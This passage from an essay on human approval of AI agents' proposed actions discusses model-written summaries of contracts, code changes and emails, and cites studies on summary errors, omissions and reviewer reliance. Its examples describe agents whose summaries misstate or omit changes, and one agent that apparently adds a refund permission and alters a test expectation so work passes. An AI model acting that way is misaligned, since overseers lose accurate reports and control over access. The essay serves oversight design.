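A language model can read the text and find in seconds that clause 22 makes it easier for the courier to leave than for the shop, a fact that no schema can express.

A summary can also show a reviewer where to look. Suppose Nadia has ten minutes, enough to read 2,400 words, a fifth of the contract. If she starts at the beginning and the clause that matters could be anywhere, she has a 20% chance of reaching it. A summary that pointed her to the right clause seven times in ten would raise that chance to 70%.

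Models may miss less when they know what to look for. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models reported "no related clause" when the contract did contain a clause about the legal risk in question. The rate was about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1 and over 30% for one small open model. A model that writes a general summary has to decide which clauses matter, so it probably misses more.

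Code reviewers also need a statement of purpose. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that they have to reconstruct the intent of AI-written code before they can check the code against it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half also put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. A diff can't help with that because it doesn't show what the problem is. The best statement of purpose is often the user's request, which software can quote directly. But the request may be a single vague line while the change touches 46 files. In that case, a model can group the edits and propose a reason for each group.

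### When exact data is overwhelming

GitLab's *Fix bare JSON visualization of proposed command runs in Duo Agentic Chat*, a report in the company's issue tracker, describes an exact display that people found hard to use. The approval box showed each command as raw JSON, with the arguments before the program's name, so readers had to reverse the order to understand it. When the agent proposed creating an issue, the box included the issue's entire text and filled the chat. The report calls this overwhelming, especially for people who don't know how commands work, and requests a short model-written summary with a control that reveals the raw command.

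Fixed code could solve much of this by putting the program first, removing the brackets and shortening the long text. GitLab's report also proposes a hard-coded list of common calls, such as creating a folder, although it would hide the raw command for these. A model is more useful for an unusual command that no template covers. But the users who most need the model's description can't read the command, so they can't check the description for mistakes.

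### How often summaries of code are wrong

Coding agents already summarise long artifacts when they describe their own pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the description with the code in 23,247 requests by five agents. They classed 1.7% as highly inconsistent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 descriptions that they had judged by hand to be partly or wholly inconsistent:

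| Fault in the description | Share |
|---|---|
| Claims changes that the code doesn't contain | 45.4% |
| Understates the scope of the change | 22.0% |
| Consists of placeholder or generic text | 18.8% |

The 1.7% comes from a crude score based on whether the description's length fits the size of the change, whether the agent edited the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. On 600 requests labelled by hand, the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. It would almost certainly pass a description that covered a large renaming well but left out one altered permission.

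Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent requests and 80.0% of the others. They may have rejected inconsistent requests because they noticed the mismatch, but Gong and colleagues also advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and unfinished templates, which suggests that some of the inconsistent requests were incomplete.

Other measurements are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to their diffs than people's were (average similarity of 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure and 0.83 against 0.78 on another). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents described single commits better than people did (0.72 against 0.68) but summarised whole pull requests slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88).

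These scores measure whether two texts are about the same things. "Adds read access" and "adds write access" would probably get nearly the same score, although the difference could decide an approval. Studies that check for individual false statements report much higher rates. Pham and Ghaleb cite one that found invented content in 20% of generated commit messages and 50% of generated review comments. Pham and Ghaleb's own sample of agents' requests, from the same collection Gong and colleagues used, dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may well do better.

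### Long documents and omissions

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included very long documents and texts in 24 languages. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary scored the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but scored those by GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

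The gaps are modest, and newer models have appeared since. But the pattern is still a concern for approvals, because a reader may take smooth writing as a sign of accuracy. One practitioner in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

A summary can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence in it is true. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of medical charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 false statements. In another study it cites, however, 47% of summaries by the older GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had false statements.

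The number of omissions people find depends heavily on how they look for them. Lin and colleagues built software that picks out the sentences in a hospital record that probably matter and checks whether the summary covers them. Two clinicians then judged its ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 0.3 in the review of 147 summaries. The two projects studied different kinds of summary, so the comparison is rough, but people who only read a summary probably notice few of its omissions.

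Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because an omission leaves no passage for a checker to inspect. They made 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version lacked a particular fact, and tested whether software could identify that version. The best method that judged only the text scored 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

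The researchers' own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the summary drops. It scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but only about 0.6 after they corrected for the effect of rewording the source. Someone also has to specify which fact to test.

Approval software could specify some facts in advance, such as an altered permission or a new payee. If code can identify such a fact, it can print it on the card, so it matters little whether the summary mentions it. Omissions are harder to prevent when only someone who understands the text would recognise what is important, such as a clause in Nadia's contract.

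### Do reviewers look only where a model points?

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on a closely related question. The researchers tested model-written review comments, which point to faults in code, rather than summaries, which describe it. In the experiment, 29 professional developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted flaws. They started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every planted flaw and was presented as the model's work.

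| Starting point | Planted flaws found | Average time | Different lines commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 42 min | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 56 min | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 57 min | 407 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model's review saved time. Developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 raised, and most of the additional problems it pointed out were minor.

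GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average, and developers without help found about half. If developers had searched as usual and added the model's findings, they would have missed about 0.58 × 0.50 = 29% of the flaws and found 71%, assuming they and the model missed flaws independently. Developers who started from the model's reviews found 50%, so they seem to have used the reviews in place of much of their own search.

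The complete review shows that pointing reviewers to flaws works when the model has identified the flaws correctly. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model should find more of these flaws. But a reviewer who searches little beyond the model's list will still miss most of the flaws it left out.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's review only after people have done their own. They also cite two experiments with more encouraging results. In one, comments already attached to a change helped reviewers find particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In the other, 11 participants found more bugs in less time with the help of software that computed which parts of a program a change affected. Computed pointers like these could also guide a reviewer through a long artifact.

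Developers may resist having to read a change before they see the model's summary of it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at the company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred a tool that began with the model's review to one that answered their questions on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also named summaries of complex pull requests as a promising use of models.

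The benefits for workload are unclear. Newman and colleagues found that keeping up with the volume was no easier for developers who used AI for review. This may be partly because overloaded developers are more likely to use AI.

### Six designs and two faults

Suppose the agent's summary of Nadia's contract reads:

> Halden will deliver the shop's parcels for two years at EUR 4.10 each. Either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice.

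The summary has two faults. Under clause 22, Halden can leave with 30 days' notice, but the shop must give 90. Clause 31, which the summary omits, allows Halden to raise the price by up to 12% a year. The several ways to combine the summary with exact data differ in which fault they would help Nadia find.

**Computed counts and slot-filled sentences.** Fixed code could print this above the summary:

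> Contract with **"Halden Logistics"**: **41** clauses, **12,000** words. **6** clauses differ from last year's contract: **4, 9, 17, 22, 31, 38**.

The sentence doesn't describe what the clauses mean, so it can't misstate their meaning. If the six clauses total 900 words, Nadia can read them in under four minutes and find both faults. This works well for renewals and standard forms. Without earlier text to compare, code can only list the amounts, percentages and dates, and the 12% might be one of sixty figures.

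An "unverified" label on a summary placed below the exact fields exposes neither fault. The label appears on every summary, accurate or not, so it gives Nadia no particular reason to doubt this one.

The label may still make Nadia more careful in general. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code, some of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers took longer over the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it differently. Putting the summary below the fields probably matters more than labelling it, since Nadia then reads the exact data first.

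*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes marking individual findings as low-confidence and showing where findings contradict each other. The low-confidence marks would be more informative than one label for everything, provided the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

**Each claim in a summary can link to its source.** If Nadia clicks on the sentence about notice, clause 22 opens and she sees both periods. The screen has to take the clause from the stored contract, because a quotation written by the model could be wrong too. If a longer summary had eight claims, each linked to 100 words, she could check them all in a little over three minutes.

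Links are useful mainly because they make checking easier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on AI unless the explanations reduce the effort of verifying its answer.

But a link always starts from a sentence in the summary, and no sentence covers clause 31, so Nadia has nothing to click. She could verify every claim, correct the notice period and still know nothing about the price rises. She might even be more confident than before, because the other claims were correct.

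Code can partly fix this by starting from the contract. If claim i links to the passages Lᵢ, then

unmentioned = whole contract \ (L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₖ)

The screen can list the unmentioned clauses by their headings. Nadia would probably notice "Price adjustment" but might overlook "Further provisions". A vague claim such as "the remaining terms are standard" could link to every other clause and leave the list empty, so a designer should limit how much text one claim can cover.

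The list will still be long if the summary is short. The software built by Lin and colleagues therefore ranks sentences. It learned from 5,000 hospital admissions which parts of a record clinicians usually include in their summaries, and it shows the highest-ranked sentences that the new summary doesn't cover. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents on average. A company with an archive of contracts and its lawyers' notes on them might be able to train something similar.

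As with the two Ruths, **a separate model that sees only the artifact** can't carry over the agent's mix-ups, such as a notice period remembered from an earlier draft. With code, it should help against the most common fault that Gong and colleagues found, because a model that sees only the diff has no memory of changes the agent intended but never made. For the same reason, it can only guess at the purpose of the work.

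The separate model can introduce its own errors. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a generated comment that warned of a database vulnerability in a change that didn't touch any database queries. The separate model may also leave out clause 31. Two models that each omit an important clause 20% of the time would both omit it 4% of the time if their omissions were independent, but they probably tend to overlook the same things. Code could show Nadia only the clauses that just one of the summaries links to, so she doesn't have to read both in full.

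Code can automatically search the contract for every name, amount and date in the summary. If the model had written EUR 4.01, the search would flag it unless the contract contained that figure. The false sentence about notice would pass because clause 22 contains "30 days".

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which evaluates summaries of financial texts, distinguishes ten types of error. Comparing the names and numbers in a summary with those in the source can catch wrong figures and some invented details, but it can't catch a missing "not", an invented cause, a dropped qualification or, if the source names both companies, a fact attached to the wrong one.

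Code can also check whether each value in the data appears in the summary, which catches some omissions. In Tom's email, it would flag the bcc address, which was in the call but not in the agent's sentence. In a contract with sixty figures, it would flag most of them, making the 12% hard to pick out.

A long artifact can be split into parts for review. Nadia could review the price, notice and liability terms one after another, each with a short summary beside the full clauses. A summary of four clauses has less to leave out, and the false sentence would be next to the text that contradicts it. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents describe single commits better than whole pull requests, which also favours smaller parts.

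But a definition in clause 1 can change what clause 31 means, and Nadia can't accept half a contract. Separate approvals make more sense for code changes whose parts can take effect independently.

### One altered permission in 1,800 lines

Omar, who maintains the shop's website, asks an agent to replace the word "client" with "customer" throughout the code. The agent proposes a change to 46 files. The diff has 1,800 lines, counting both deletions and insertions. Two of them alter a permission:

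```diff
-  support_staff: [orders.view]
+  support_staff: [orders.view, orders.refund]
```

Support staff could look at orders, and now they could also refund them. The agent may have made this edit to get a failing test to pass.

The first version of the approval screen shows only the agent's summary:

> Renames "client" to "customer" in the code and tests. Adds redirects so that old links keep working.

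Omar reads it in a few seconds and approves. The summary describes most of the change correctly, and nothing in it would lead him to ask about refunds.

The second version shows only the diff, with the files in alphabetical order. The permission is in `settings/roles.yaml`, after about 1,500 other lines. Fregnan and colleagues' participants spent six to nine minutes on files of around 50 lines, and at that pace the whole diff would take roughly four to five hours. Omar would go through a renaming much faster. He has a chance of seeing the permission, which he didn't have on the first screen, but after hundreds of identical substitutions he could easily skim past the one different line.

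The third version combines computed facts with a model's summary:

```text
CHANGE  46 files, 1,800 changed lines

ACCESS RULES       2 lines    settings/roles.yaml
   support_staff   adds "orders.refund"

Rename only    1,742 lines    41 files    "client" → "customer"
Tests             38 lines     3 files    [show diff]
Other code        18 lines     1 file     [show diff]

Summary by a model. UNVERIFIED.
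   Uses one word for people who buy from the shop.   [request]
   Renames "client" in the code and tests.           [44 files]
   Adds redirects so that old links keep working.    [routes.py]

Changed files that no sentence links to:  settings/roles.yaml
```

A salience rule puts access rules at the top, so Omar sees the new permission first. To find the lines changed only by the rename, code applies the same rename to the old files and compares the result with the new ones. The four groups add up to the full 1,800 lines, and Omar needs to read only 58 of them closely.

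The computed groups also show that 38 lines in the test files are not renames, although the summary describes the test edits as renaming. When Omar opens those lines, he might find that the agent changed what a test expects. With only the summary, he would have had no reason to look there.

Fixed code, not the summary, finds the permission on this screen. The summary is more helpful with the 18 lines of other code, because it explains that they keep old links working. Without that explanation, Omar might wonder why they are part of a renaming task. He still needs to run the tests, since another program may depend on the old word.

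### The exact part and the summary, by type of artifact

A summary adds less when code can put more of an artifact into named fields. For a payment, the agent's text can at most add a reason. For a contract, a model's summary may be the only overview Nadia has time to read, so it deserves a prominent place and the most checking.

| Artifact | Exact part | Place of a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payee, account and its history, amount, currency, total for a batch | None; the agent's stated reason can stay collapsed below the fields |
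| Email | All recipients, subject, attachments, and the full body if it is of ordinary length | Only for a long body or attachment, below the recipients and linked to the text |
| Permission change | Who gains or loses which access, how many files or people it covers, when it ends | None for the change itself; a reason below it, marked as unverified |
| Small patch | The whole diff, with changed settings shown as old and new values | One sentence of purpose below the diff |
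| Large patch | Changes that match a risk rule, counts that add up to the total, the full diff on request | Directly below the counts, with edits grouped by purpose, every claim linked and unmentioned files listed |
| Contract | Parties, amounts, dates, clauses that differ from an earlier version, the full text and its hash | Above the full text, with every claim linked and unmentioned clauses listed; a lawyer should still read a contract with high stakes |
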